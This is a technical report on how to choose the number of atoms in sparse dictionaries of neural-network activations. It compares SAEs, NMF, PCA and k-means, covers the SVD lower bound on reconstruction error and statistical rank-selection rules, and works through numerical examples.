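# Choosing the Number of Concepts in a Sparse Dictionary of Neural Activations

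## Activations, dictionaries and the numbers that describe them

Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each piece of input, such as a token (a word or word fragment) in a sentence or a whole image. The vector's length is the activation dimension, d. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what trained networks compute, want to know what these vectors represent. Reading them one entry at a time mostly fails, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things.

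A sparse dictionary is a fixed set of K directions in the activation space, learned from data so that a weighted sum of just a few of them approximates any given activation vector. These directions are called atoms or concepts, though a "concept" in this sense need not match anything a person would recognise.

Whoever trains the dictionary has to pick K first, and published choices vary widely. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) used 10 concepts for an autoencoder on an image classifier. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 16 million for one on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

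### One optimisation problem, four methods

Run N inputs through the network, stack the activation vectors as rows, and the result is the activation matrix A, with N rows and d columns. A dictionary replaces each row x by a code z, a list of K weights that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the row as

x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_K v_K

where v₁ to v_K are the atoms and b is a constant offset. Put the codes into an N × K matrix Z and the atoms into the columns of a d × K matrix D. Leaving the offset aside, the claim is that A ≈ ZDᵀ.

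Several older techniques fit this form. Fel and colleagues showed that the methods then in use for extracting concepts from image classifiers all solve one problem:

minimise ‖A − ZDᵀ‖² over Z and D, subject to a constraint

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Only the constraint differs.

| Method | Constraint | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | each row of Z holds a single 1, the rest zeros | one atom per input, at fixed strength |
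| Principal component analysis (PCA) | DᵀD = I: atoms have unit length and are mutually perpendicular | nearly every atom on every input, weights of either sign |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0 | a moderate number of atoms, only ever added |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Z = ψ(A) for a neural network ψ, with a cap on the non-zero entries | few atoms, with weights that ψ computes |

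The constraints affect both reconstruction error and sparsity. On the image network ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. The methods with higher error also had more zero weights, with a share of zero for PCA, 0.44 for NMF and 0.95 for k-means. PCA has the lowest error because no other set of K directions can achieve a lower squared error. But its atoms follow variance, so it may miss a concept that every image in a class shares. If every picture in the "dog" class contains a dog's head, for example, the head contributes little to the variation within the class. K-means must assign each picture to a single cluster, even when the picture contains several things.

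Without any constraint, the problem becomes trivial once K reaches d, because any d linearly independent atoms can reconstruct every activation exactly. So a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is interesting only if each input is limited to a few of them.

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with k-means and PCA. K-means divides the activation space into K regions and represents each region by one fixed point. An SAE that uses s of its K atoms at a time can have as many regions as there are ways to choose s atoms from K, and within each region its output varies linearly with the input. Clustering the data and running a separate PCA in each cluster is even more accurate, but the fifth weight in one cluster is then unrelated to the fifth weight in another. An SAE gives up some accuracy so that each atom has the same direction in every region where it is used.

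### Why anyone wants more atoms than dimensions

The usual reason is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". The survey's formal definition requires that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

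An activation space can represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can be represented by three unit vectors in a plane, at 120° to one another, so that each pair has inner product −½. If only one feature is present, with strength t, the activation is t times that feature's vector, and its inner products with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero gives the exact strength of all three features. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were present. The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together.

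That condition is plausible for text and images. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the intuition behind SAEs, which is that a dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or picture contains very few. PCA cannot supply a direction for each concept because it returns at most d directions. An overcomplete dictionary, with K larger than d, has enough candidate directions, but Shi and colleagues caution that these are not necessarily the network's own features.

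### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder computes the code and its decoder rebuilds the activation:

z = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is a K × d matrix with one row per atom, c is a list of K biases, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of D are the atoms. Training adjusts E, D, c and b to make ‖x − x̂‖² small over many activations. For a fixed D, a slow search on every input could find better codes, but the encoder computes each code in a single pass. Shi and colleagues trace this restriction to an argument that the network itself could hardly use information that takes an iterative search to extract. The argument's proponents did not test it.

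The main SAE variants differ in how they make z sparse. The original recipe uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, and adds an L1 penalty, λ(|z₁| + … + |z_K|), to the loss. This penalty charges for the size of a weight as well as for its presence, so the surviving weights come out too small. It also has a loophole: shrink the codes, stretch the atoms to compensate, and the penalty falls while nothing else changes. The usual fix is to hold every atom at unit length. TopK, which Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced for small image datasets, drops the penalty and simply keeps the s largest values for each input. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each atom its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, values above it pass through unchanged, and the penalty counts non-zero weights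 without regard to their size. (A count has no useful gradient with respect to a threshold, so they estimate one from the inputs that land close to it.)

With TopK, the active count is the same for every input. It varies with the other two, and with a later variant that picks the largest values across a whole batch of inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that such a dictionary uses very few atoms for some inputs and many for others. The active count s is therefore generally an average.

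### A small example

Let d = 3 and K = 4, with atoms

v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 1, 0), v₃ = (0, 0, 1), v₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

and no offset. The activation to rebuild is x = (3.4, 3.7, 1), and the code may use two atoms. The best pair is v₃ with weight 1 and v₄ with weight 5:

x̂ = 1·(0, 0, 1) + 5·(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 1)

The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.25. With only the first three atoms, the best two-atom code would use v₁ and v₂, miss the third coordinate, and leave a squared error of 1. The fourth atom reduces the error to a quarter of that with the same number of active atoms, because it points in roughly the same direction as this activation.

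The encoder still has to find that code, and taking inner products of x with the atoms does this poorly. The inner products are 3.4, 3.7, 1 and 5, so TopK with s = 2 would keep v₂ and v₄, count the second coordinate twice, and produce (3, 7.7, 0), with an error above 17. An encoder can avoid this by letting overlapping atoms inhibit each other. If E has the rows (1, −0.75, 0), (−4/3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), the values before σ are 0.625, −0.83, 1 and 5. TopK then correctly keeps v₃ and v₄, as does JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.8.

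A plain ReLU keeps three atoms, since 0.625 is positive. Keeping only two requires lower biases. Lowering each by 0.7, for example, also shrinks the weights of those two atoms to 0.3 and 4.3, which illustrates the shrinkage problem. The reconstruction becomes (2.58, 3.44, 0.3), and the error rises to 1.23, about five times the error of TopK and JumpReLU with the same two atoms.

### The measures

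The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared error with the error of a guess that ignores the input and always returns the average activation x̄:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

with both sums over all N inputs. Zero means perfect reconstruction; one means no better than the average. If x̄ were zero in the example above, that single input would add 0.25 to the top and 26.25 to the bottom. Gao and colleagues report their errors in this normalised form, but first centre each activation vector and scale it to unit length. A paper that skips this step is measuring a slightly different thing, and small gaps in FVU between papers should carry little weight.

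Two simpler numbers describe the shape of the dictionary. The active count is s = (1/N) Σ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the code z. The expansion factor is K/d, which is 4/3 in the example.

FVU is silent on whether the code holds anything a person might want to know. For that, researchers use probes. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, for instance texts marked as French or not French. It estimates the probability of the label as

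p = logistic(w·x + a)

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and training picks the weights w and the constant a. The same probe can take the code z as its input instead of x, in which case it has K weights to fit instead of d. A sparse probe with m atoms may use only m chosen entries of the code, all other weights being zero. Gao and colleagues use the strictest version, m = 1. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks they fit a separate probe to every atom (using its value before TopK) and record the loss of the best one. A low loss means that one atom tracks the labelled property by itself.

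A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. A linear probe can also fail on a property that the activations do encode. They give the example of two independent, equally rare yes-or-no features f₁ and f₂ stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU reads f₁ correctly except when both features are present, but no linear readout can explain more than half of the variance in f₁, however rare the features are.

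### Notation, and the choice that K leaves open

The papers do not use letters consistently. Fel and colleagues use k for the number of concepts, while Gao and colleagues use it for the number of active atoms and, in a footnote, for the number of atoms that a probe may read. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), which tracks a language model's representations through training, uses capital K for the number of active atoms and n for the dictionary size. The "Symbol" column below gives the letters used in the rest of this report.

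| Quantity | Symbol | Fel and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Budd and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation dimension | d | p | d | n | n | m |
| Dictionary size | K | k | n | M | d | d̂ |
| Active count | s | K (a cap) | k or L0 | L0 | K (in TopK) | L0 |
| Atoms open to a probe | m | – | k | – | – | q |

The network determines d. The experimenter sets the active count directly in TopK and indirectly, through λ, in the penalised variants. K is entirely the experimenter's choice. It fixes the shapes of E and D, so it must be set before training starts, and its "true" value cannot be read from A. Shi and colleagues use separate symbols for the dictionary size and the unknown number of features in the network. They cite a warning from the team behind Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma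 2 models, that training 30 million atoms would not establish that there are 30 million features. Some atoms may overlap, and some may be dead, meaning they almost never receive a non-zero weight.

The training loss can't determine the choice of K either. With s fixed, the lowest achievable error never rises as K grows, because a larger dictionary can leave its extra atoms unused. In the example, a fifth atom pointing along x would reduce the error for that input to zero with a single weight. With one such atom for every activation, the reconstruction is perfect. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active atom per input, as unstructured and uninteresting, because its atoms fill the space densely and its code only identifies each input.

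## The singular value decomposition as a baseline for small dictionaries

The training loss cannot determine K, but a dictionary with fewer atoms than dimensions can be compared with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation. The SVD gives the lowest squared error that any K atoms could reach. It needs no dictionary training, and one computation covers every K up to the dimension d.

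### The Eckart–Young theorem

Assuming there are at least as many inputs as dimensions, the SVD writes the activation matrix as a sum of d pieces:

A = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + … + σ_d p_d q_dᵀ

The vectors q₁ to q_d, called the singular directions, are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space. The vectors p₁ to p_d are also perpendicular unit vectors, but each has one entry per input, proportional to that input's position along the matching singular direction. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0 measure how much of A lies along each direction.

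The first r pieces together form the rank-r SVD. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span.) Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that no other matrix of rank r or less comes closer to A. For every such matrix B,

‖A − B‖² ≥ σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_d

and the rank-r SVD achieves equality.

Every row of a dictionary's reconstruction ZDᵀ is a weighted sum of the same K atoms, so ZDᵀ has rank at most K, and its squared error is at least σ²_{K+1} + … + σ²_d. This bound holds however the codes are computed, so it covers k-means, NMF, an SAE, and a dictionary whose codes come from an exhaustive search.

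To prove this, let S be the subspace that the K atoms span. No code can give a better reconstruction of an activation than its perpendicular projection onto S. The squared lengths of these projections, summed over all inputs, equal c₁σ₁² + … + c_dσ_d², where c_i is the squared length of the projection of q_i onto S. Each c_i is between 0 and 1, and they sum to the dimension of S, which is at most K. The total is therefore largest, and the error smallest, when c_i = 1 for the K largest singular values and 0 for the rest, which means choosing atoms that span q₁ to q_K.

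At K = d the bound falls to zero and it stays there for every larger dictionary, so it gives no guidance above d.

### Centring

The theorem applies to whatever matrix one feeds into it, and for a dictionary with an offset b the right matrix is not A itself. For given codes and atoms, the best offset is the average of what the atoms leave over. Substituting it has the same effect as subtracting the column averages from both A and Z. The product of the centred codes and Dᵀ still has rank at most K, so the bound holds with the singular values of the centred matrix. This is the error of PCA. Writing λ_i = σ_i²/N for the variance along the i-th direction of the centred data,

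FVU ≥ (λ_{K+1} + … + λ_d) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

NMF cannot use centred activations, because centring makes some of them negative, and NMF normally has no offset, so its bound comes from the uncentred matrix. The centred and uncentred bounds differ by at most the effect of one atom, because an uncentred SVD with K + 1 directions always does at least as well as a centred one with K.

They can look very different as percentages, though. Suppose the average activation has squared length 300 and the variance around it is 100. A single direction along the average then accounts for at least 75% of the squared size of A, although it barely distinguishes one input from another. Someone who plots this as "variance explained" will conclude that very few atoms are enough.

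The weights in k-means add up to 1 on every input, so K cluster centres span only K − 1 directions around the average. K clusters therefore can't beat a centred SVD with K − 1 directions.

The bound holds only for the matrix used to compute it. An SVD fitted to training activations isn't necessarily optimal on held-out ones, so a strict bound on held-out error requires an SVD of the held-out activations. If the dictionary uses rescaled activations, the SVD should use the same rescaling.

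### Reading the variance curve

Suppose d = 8 and the centred activations have variances 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 along their singular directions. These add up to 100, so the lowest possible FVU is easy to calculate.

| Atoms K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible FVU | 50% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 6% | 3% | 0% |

An FVU of 10% requires at least five atoms, because any dictionary with four leaves at least 15% of the variance unexplained. A dictionary with constraints on its codes may need more than five. If a sparse dictionary with five atoms has an FVU of 15%, the constraints raise its FVU by 5 percentage points. This is equivalent to losing one atom, since an unconstrained dictionary reaches 15% with four.

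In practice, the measured gap includes both the error caused by the constraint and the error caused by imperfect fitting. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) extracts concepts with NMF and points out that finding the best NMF is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The usual procedure alternates between fitting the codes and fitting the atoms, and settles in a local minimum. An SAE's one-pass encoder can add further error.

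The curve limits K but not the active count s. A sparse dictionary can use different atoms for different inputs, so it can have a lower error than the rank-s SVD while using only s atoms for each input.

### Rules for choosing a rank

The curve gives the minimum K for a given error target, but the analyst still has to choose the target. Statisticians have several rules for deciding how many SVD components to keep, which differ mostly in how they define noise.

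The simplest rule is to keep a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. This rule has no model of noise, so noise counts as variance to be explained, which can make K far too large. For example, if 1,000 dimensions each have noise of variance 1, and ten directions each carry an extra variance of 100, the total variance is 2,000 and the ten directions hold 1,010 of it. Reaching 90%, or 1,800, takes another 790 directions of pure noise, so the rule gives K = 800 when ten would be enough.

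Looking for an elbow avoids this. One plots the variances in descending order and cuts where they flatten out, assuming that noise produces a flat tail and real structure produces larger variances. In the eight-dimensional example, the variances fall steeply to the third and then level off at about 5, which suggests K = 3. However, many spectra decline smoothly, without an elbow, and the apparent position of an elbow can depend on whether the axes are logarithmic.

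Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, chooses the number of directions by comparing A with shuffled data instead of by eye. In a common version, the researcher shuffles each column of A separately, which keeps the variance of every dimension but destroys the correlations between dimensions, and then computes the variances along the singular directions of the shuffled matrix. After repeating both steps many times, the researcher keeps the leading directions of A whose variance exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the shuffled values. This method assumes that noise is independent across dimensions.

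With many inputs and equal variance in all eight dimensions of the example, every shuffled value is close to the average of 12.5, so the rule keeps two directions. The third, at 10, is too small to keep, partly because the very large first value raises the average.

Matan Gavish and David Donoho (2014) start from an explicit model: A is a low-rank matrix plus independent noise with the same standard deviation τ in every entry. They then ask which cut-off brings the truncated SVD closest to the noise-free matrix. With β = d/N, the answer is to keep singular values above c(β)·τ·√N, where

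c(β) = √( 2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)) )

For a square matrix, c is 4/√3, or about 2.31. When inputs far outnumber dimensions, as they usually do with activations, c approaches √2, and the rule keeps a direction if its variance is more than twice the noise variance. In that limit, the observed variance is the signal variance plus the noise variance. Keeping a direction adds its noise to the reconstruction, while dropping it loses its signal, so a direction is worth keeping when its signal variance exceeds the noise variance.

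If the noise variance in the example is 4, the cut-off is 8 and K = 3. When the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value. The median variance here is 5, which puts the cut-off at 10, exactly the variance of the third direction. Eight dimensions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how sensitive the rule can be to the noise level.

Cross-validation would seem to avoid such modelling, but simply holding out some inputs doesn't work. To reconstruct a held-out input, one projects it onto the K directions, which uses the very values one is trying to predict, and the error keeps falling as K grows. Art Owen and Patrick Perry's bi-cross-validation (2009) holds out a block of rows and a block of columns together. Split A into four blocks, with A₁₁ hidden, and predict it as

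Â₁₁ = A₁₂ (A₂₂)⁺_K A₂₁

where (A₂₂)⁺_K is the pseudo-inverse of the rank-K SVD of A₂₂. In a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), for instance, the hidden 2 comes out correctly as 4 × 3 / 6. One repeats this for different blocks and picks the K with the lowest error. The noise in the hidden block has to be independent of the noise elsewhere, which is doubtful for tokens from the same document, so whole documents should go into the same block of rows. Owen and Perry also adapted the method to NMF, where the SVD-based rules don't directly apply.

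Effective rank, as Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli defined it in 2007, measures the spread of the singular values without a cut-off. It equals exp(−Σ s̃_i ln s̃_i), where s̃_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r. The example gives 7.0. A common variation uses variances in place of singular values and gives 4.7. Noise counts as additional dimensions, so the variance-based version gives about 194 in the 1,000-dimensional case above.

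| Rule | What it assumes about noise | K in the eight-dimensional example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold (FVU of 10%) | Nothing; noise is variance like any other | 5 |
| Elbow | Noise gives a flat tail | 3 |
| Parallel analysis | Noise is independent across dimensions | 2 |
| Gavish–Donoho | Noise is independent, with equal variance in every entry | 3, if that variance is 4 |
| Bi-cross-validation | Noise in the hidden block is independent of the rest | Needs the whole matrix |
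| Effective rank | Nothing; noise adds dimensions | 7.0 or 4.7 |

So the same eight numbers can be used to justify anything from two atoms to seven. The noise-based rules have a deeper problem with neural activations, because it isn't clear what the noise would be. A trained network normally computes its activations deterministically, without measurement error. A direction with little variance may belong to a rare feature. For example, a feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 contributes a variance of about 0.01, and a rule that treats small variances as noise will discard it.

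The rank of the data can also differ from the number of concepts. The three features at 120° in a plane, from the earlier example of superposition, have rank two, so no rule based on singular values can return three. I would therefore use these rules to decide how large a subspace to reconstruct, not to count the concepts in it.

### What the constraints cost on three image networks

Fel and colleagues (2023) show how close concept extraction comes to the SVD in practice. Their comparison covers three image networks: ResNet50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. Each k-means code has a single non-zero weight, so the 0.95 share of zeros for k-means implies a K of about 20.

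| | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relative error (lower is better)** | | | |
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| NMF | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| k-means | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| **Share of zero weights** | | | |
| PCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NMF | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| k-means | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Instability (lower is better)** | | | |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
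| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| k-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

NMF's error is within 0.02 or 0.03 of PCA's on every network, while the error of k-means is 0.11 or 0.12 higher than PCA's. These errors may not be FVUs, because the measure's name, relative ℓ₂, suggests a ratio of lengths, which must be squared to give a share of the squared size. On ResNet50, squaring gives about 0.29 for PCA, 0.32 for NMF and 0.44 for k-means. On either reading, requiring non-negativity adds much less error than allowing only one atom per input.

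The ranking reverses for stability, as it does for sparsity, and PCA does worst by a wide margin. Fel and colleagues measured stability by running each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, pairing the atoms across runs and comparing their directions.

Part of the explanation may be that PCA's individual directions are poorly determined when their variances are close. In the eight-dimensional example, the fourth and fifth directions both have variance 5, so any two perpendicular directions in their plane give the same error, and a slight change in the data can swap one pair for another. The plane, and therefore the variance curve, can remain stable when this happens. The instability is a reason not to interpret individual PCA atoms, but it does not undermine the bound.

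People also find PCA's atoms hard to interpret. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, tested this with 157 participants. Each saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to say which of five sets of example images showed the same concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The test covered ResNet50 and Inception-V3 on ImageNet, and ResNet50 on a dataset of bird species.

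| | ResNet50, ImageNet | Inception-V3, ImageNet | ResNet50, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 74.4% | 62.6% | 81.1% |
| k-means | 66.3% | 44.8% | 78.6% |
| PCA | 37.8% | 40.0% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001), but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only on Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues explain NMF's advantage over PCA geometrically. Suppose activations vary along two positive axes, one for "mouth" and one for "eyes". PCA centres the data and then picks new perpendicular directions through the average, at least one of which points partly towards negative values that have no meaning after a ReLU. NMF can recover the two original axes. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) similarly argue in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* that PCA's positive and negative contributions cancel, so no single direction makes sense on its own.

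This favours using the SVD as a baseline for evaluating a dictionary and another method to build it. The human study used only one dictionary size, K = 10, so it doesn't show how more atoms would affect interpretability.

### How concept extraction methods set K

Supervised methods start with labelled examples of each concept, so the researcher does not have to choose the number of concepts, K. Schwalbe (2022), in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, separates these methods from those that mine concepts from the activations. Researchers using mining methods must choose K, and for most of these methods they have done so by hand or by convention.

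Many of these methods handle one image class at a time, so their K is smaller than the total number of concepts. Ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 10,000 atoms, about five times the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet50's last feature layer. Fel and colleagues note that the combined dictionary is typically overcomplete for this reason. The SVD bound applies separately to each class's activations and K, not to the combined dictionary.

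*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments, clusters the segments' activations, and discards segments that don't resemble the rest of their cluster. This removes rare concepts by design, whatever the value of K. In pictures of police vans, for example, asphalt appears in nearly every image and forms a cluster, while ACE discards grass that appears in only one.

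*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses ten clusters per class by default, though users can change the number. It takes 50 images and divides each into 15, 50 and 80 segments at three resolutions, so the ten clusters hold roughly 7,250 segments.

Collins and colleagues also leave K to the user, and their results show how the choice affects the atoms when K is very small. They applied NMF to small sets of photographs, some with as few as five images, and raised K one at a time. On pictures of a gymnast, a single atom covered most of her body. Two atoms separated her midsection from her limbs, three distinguished her arms from her legs, and a fourth covered the beam. Each K describes the images at a different level of detail, and none is the correct one. The sequence isn't reliable, since Collins and colleagues warn that a single atom may highlight the background instead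 of the object.

In CRAFT, Fel, Picard and colleagues keep K far below both d and the number of image crops, and add detail by splitting only the concepts that are hard to understand. To split a concept, they take the 10% of crops on which it is strongest and run NMF again on those crops' activations at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the concept's components.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested the result by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. For machine-learning experts, accuracy rose from 70.2% on the original concepts to 74.8% on the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). For other participants, it rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). About three quarters of participants thought a crop that belonged to both groups fitted better with the sub-concept. The evidence for finer concepts is modest, but the method at least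 adds atoms where someone needs them.

Zhang and colleagues made the most systematic sweep over K in this line of work, from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and all 200 bird classes. They tested the reconstructed activations by feeding them back into the rest of the network, not by measuring reconstruction error. They checked how often the network's prediction stayed the same and how much the score for the correct class changed. Both measures improved with K for every method. PCA was best, k-means was worst, and NMF started close to PCA but fell further behind as K grew. With 30 or more concepts, running the network on the PCA or NMF reconstructions reduced its accuracy by 2 to 5 percent.

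Zhang and colleagues attribute the widening gap to two limitations of NMF, its non-negativity and its lack of an offset. They also observe that PCA keeps its existing directions and adds another when K increases, whereas NMF has to rebalance all its atoms. A single PCA therefore gives the error for every K, while an NMF or k-means curve requires a new fit for each value of K. Zhang and colleagues' full evaluation took around 1,000 hours of computing time.

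*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) chooses the number of concepts, K, with an explicit rule based on reconstruction error. It extracts concepts from models that process both images and text, decomposing the activations for one output token at a time, such as "dog". The decomposition uses semi-NMF, a variant of NMF in which only the codes have to be non-negative. The paper sets K = 20 for all tokens because this was generally the smallest K that at least halved the squared error relative to K = 0.

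That is a fixed threshold with a loose target, which a single atom would meet in the eight-dimensional example. The error at K = 0 is the total squared size of the activations, including their average, so an atom along the average could account for much of the reduction unless the activations are centred first.

The same work reports results for K = 10, 20, 30 and 50 on the tokens "dog" and "cat". The match between concepts and images, measured with the vision-language model CLIP, stayed high at every K. The overlap between different concepts tended to fall as K rose. Neither measure gives a reason to stop at 20, and the only argument against a larger K is that users have more concepts to look through.

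Some researchers set K to the number of labelled classes. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) works with CLIP and matches each learned direction to exactly one image class, so its k-means baseline has one cluster per class, or 500 in the main experiments. This choice suits a test of whether the atoms line up with classes, but it is poorly suited to finding features that classes share, such as fur or wheels.

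*ConSim* (2025) instead tunes K for the explanation's purpose, which is to help another language model predict a classifier's outputs. It tries K = 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500, and uses two validation sets of 40 samples to pick the best value for each combination of dataset and method. NMF and independent component analysis sometimes ran out of time at large K.

The best K was often very high, which *ConSim* attributes to the explanations including only the most important concepts. A large dictionary therefore put no extra burden on the reader. This weakens the usual case for keeping K small, since the number of concepts to learn can be chosen separately from the number to show.

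Task accuracy is a weak guide to the number of concepts even when the concepts are part of the model. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) trains an image classifier together with a set of concepts. On CIFAR10, a dataset with ten classes of small images, accuracy was 91.51% with 5 concepts and 91.58% with 15. The example images showed a much clearer difference, as 5 concepts missed some of what was in the dataset, while 15 captured more of it but included repetitions.

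### Testing a dictionary for redundancy

Applying the SVD to the dictionary D instead of the activations can reveal repeated atoms. If many atoms point in nearly the same direction, a few singular directions will account for most of D.

In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) use the singular value decomposition to choose the size of a dictionary whose atoms are CLIP-style embeddings of words. They start with 2,139 common verbs and nouns from video captions. From the singular values of this dictionary, they find the smallest number of directions that account for a chosen share of its total squared norm. They then select that many words from the list, one at a time, each time taking the word whose embedding has the largest component outside the span of those already selected.

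They tested the pruned vocabularies by measuring how well similarities between the videos' codes correlated with human ratings. A share of 90% leaves 343 words, and a share of 50% leaves 79.

| Vocabulary | Number of words | Rank correlation with human ratings (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,139 | 56.3 |
| Pruned, 90% | 343 | 51.4 |
| Pruned, 50% | 79 | 42.1 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 52.3 |

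Peirone and colleagues seem to understate the effect of pruning when they conclude that the vocabulary compresses heavily without significant loss. The smaller of the two pruned vocabularies loses a quarter of the correlation, and the larger one loses nearly all of the method's lead over SpLiCE, an earlier technique that scores 50.9. A slightly longer list that GPT-5.4 generated from a prompt does about as well as the larger pruned vocabulary.

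The test is also biased against overcomplete dictionaries. D has at most d non-zero singular values, so every atom beyond the d-th looks redundant. A dense code can do without an atom that is a linear combination of others, but a sparse code may need it, because replacing it can take several atoms. The small dictionary from the previous section, with the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), has squared singular values of 2, 1 and 1, so three directions account for all of it. If the selection breaks ties by taking the first atom in the list, it keeps the first three atoms and drops the fourth. But the fourth atom cut the squared error from 1 to 0.25 when the code could use only two atoms.

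Clustering the atoms is a better way to find near-duplicates. In a separate analysis, Peirone and colleagues ran k-means on the embeddings of another vocabulary. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. This gave 120 clusters of related terms, such as "kitchen", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". The 25 most active concepts for an image class came from a median of 16 different clusters, so even a vocabulary full of synonyms produced fairly varied codes. The median fell to 9 without the component of their model that adjusts each concept's relevance to the input.

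## Reconstruction error in dictionaries larger than the activation dimension

The SVD bound gives no guidance once K reaches d, because it allows every input to use all the atoms. A sparse code uses at most s atoms per input, so each reconstruction lies in the span of those atoms, and this subspace can differ between inputs.

The error of an overcomplete dictionary therefore depends on each activation's distance from the nearest of these small subspaces. Singular values don't determine these distances, because they measure only the whole dataset's variance in each direction.

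### A thousand atoms in a hundred dimensions

An artificial example shows how far the SVD can be from the right answer. Let d = 100, and suppose that a network represents each of 1,000 concepts by a different unit vector. Each input contains exactly one concept, all concepts are equally common, and the activation is that concept's vector. Suppose also that the vectors add up to zero, so the data are centred, and that the variance is the same in every direction.

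One way to build such a set is to take ten groups of 100 mutually perpendicular unit vectors and rotate the groups so that their sums cancel. The squared inner products with any fixed unit vector add up to 1 within each group and 10 over all ten groups, so the variance in every direction is 10/1,000 = 0.01.

The total variance is 1, so each singular direction explains 1% of it. Explaining 90% takes 90 directions, and therefore 90 coefficients per input. The dictionary of 1,000 atoms reconstructs every activation exactly with one active atom. A simple encoder, TopK with s = 1, can find this code. An activation's inner product with its own atom is 1 and with any other atom is smaller, so TopK keeps the right atom at the right weight.

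None of the usual rules for choosing a rank comes near K = 1,000. A 90% variance threshold gives a rank of 90, and the effective rank is 100. The variance curve has no elbow. Parallel analysis and the Gavish–Donoho rule (with the noise level estimated from the median) keep no directions, because no direction's variance stands out from the rest.

No function of the singular values can determine the number of concepts, because it must return the same K whenever the singular values are the same. Five of the ten groups, rotated so that their sums cancel, would give 500 concepts with the same singular values as all ten. Gaussian noise with variance 0.01 in every direction would also have these singular values, but it contains no concepts.

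The example also shows that error can keep falling long after K passes d. With s = 1 and only 900 of the 1,000 atoms, one input in ten has no matching atom, and the nearest remaining atom usually approximates it poorly.

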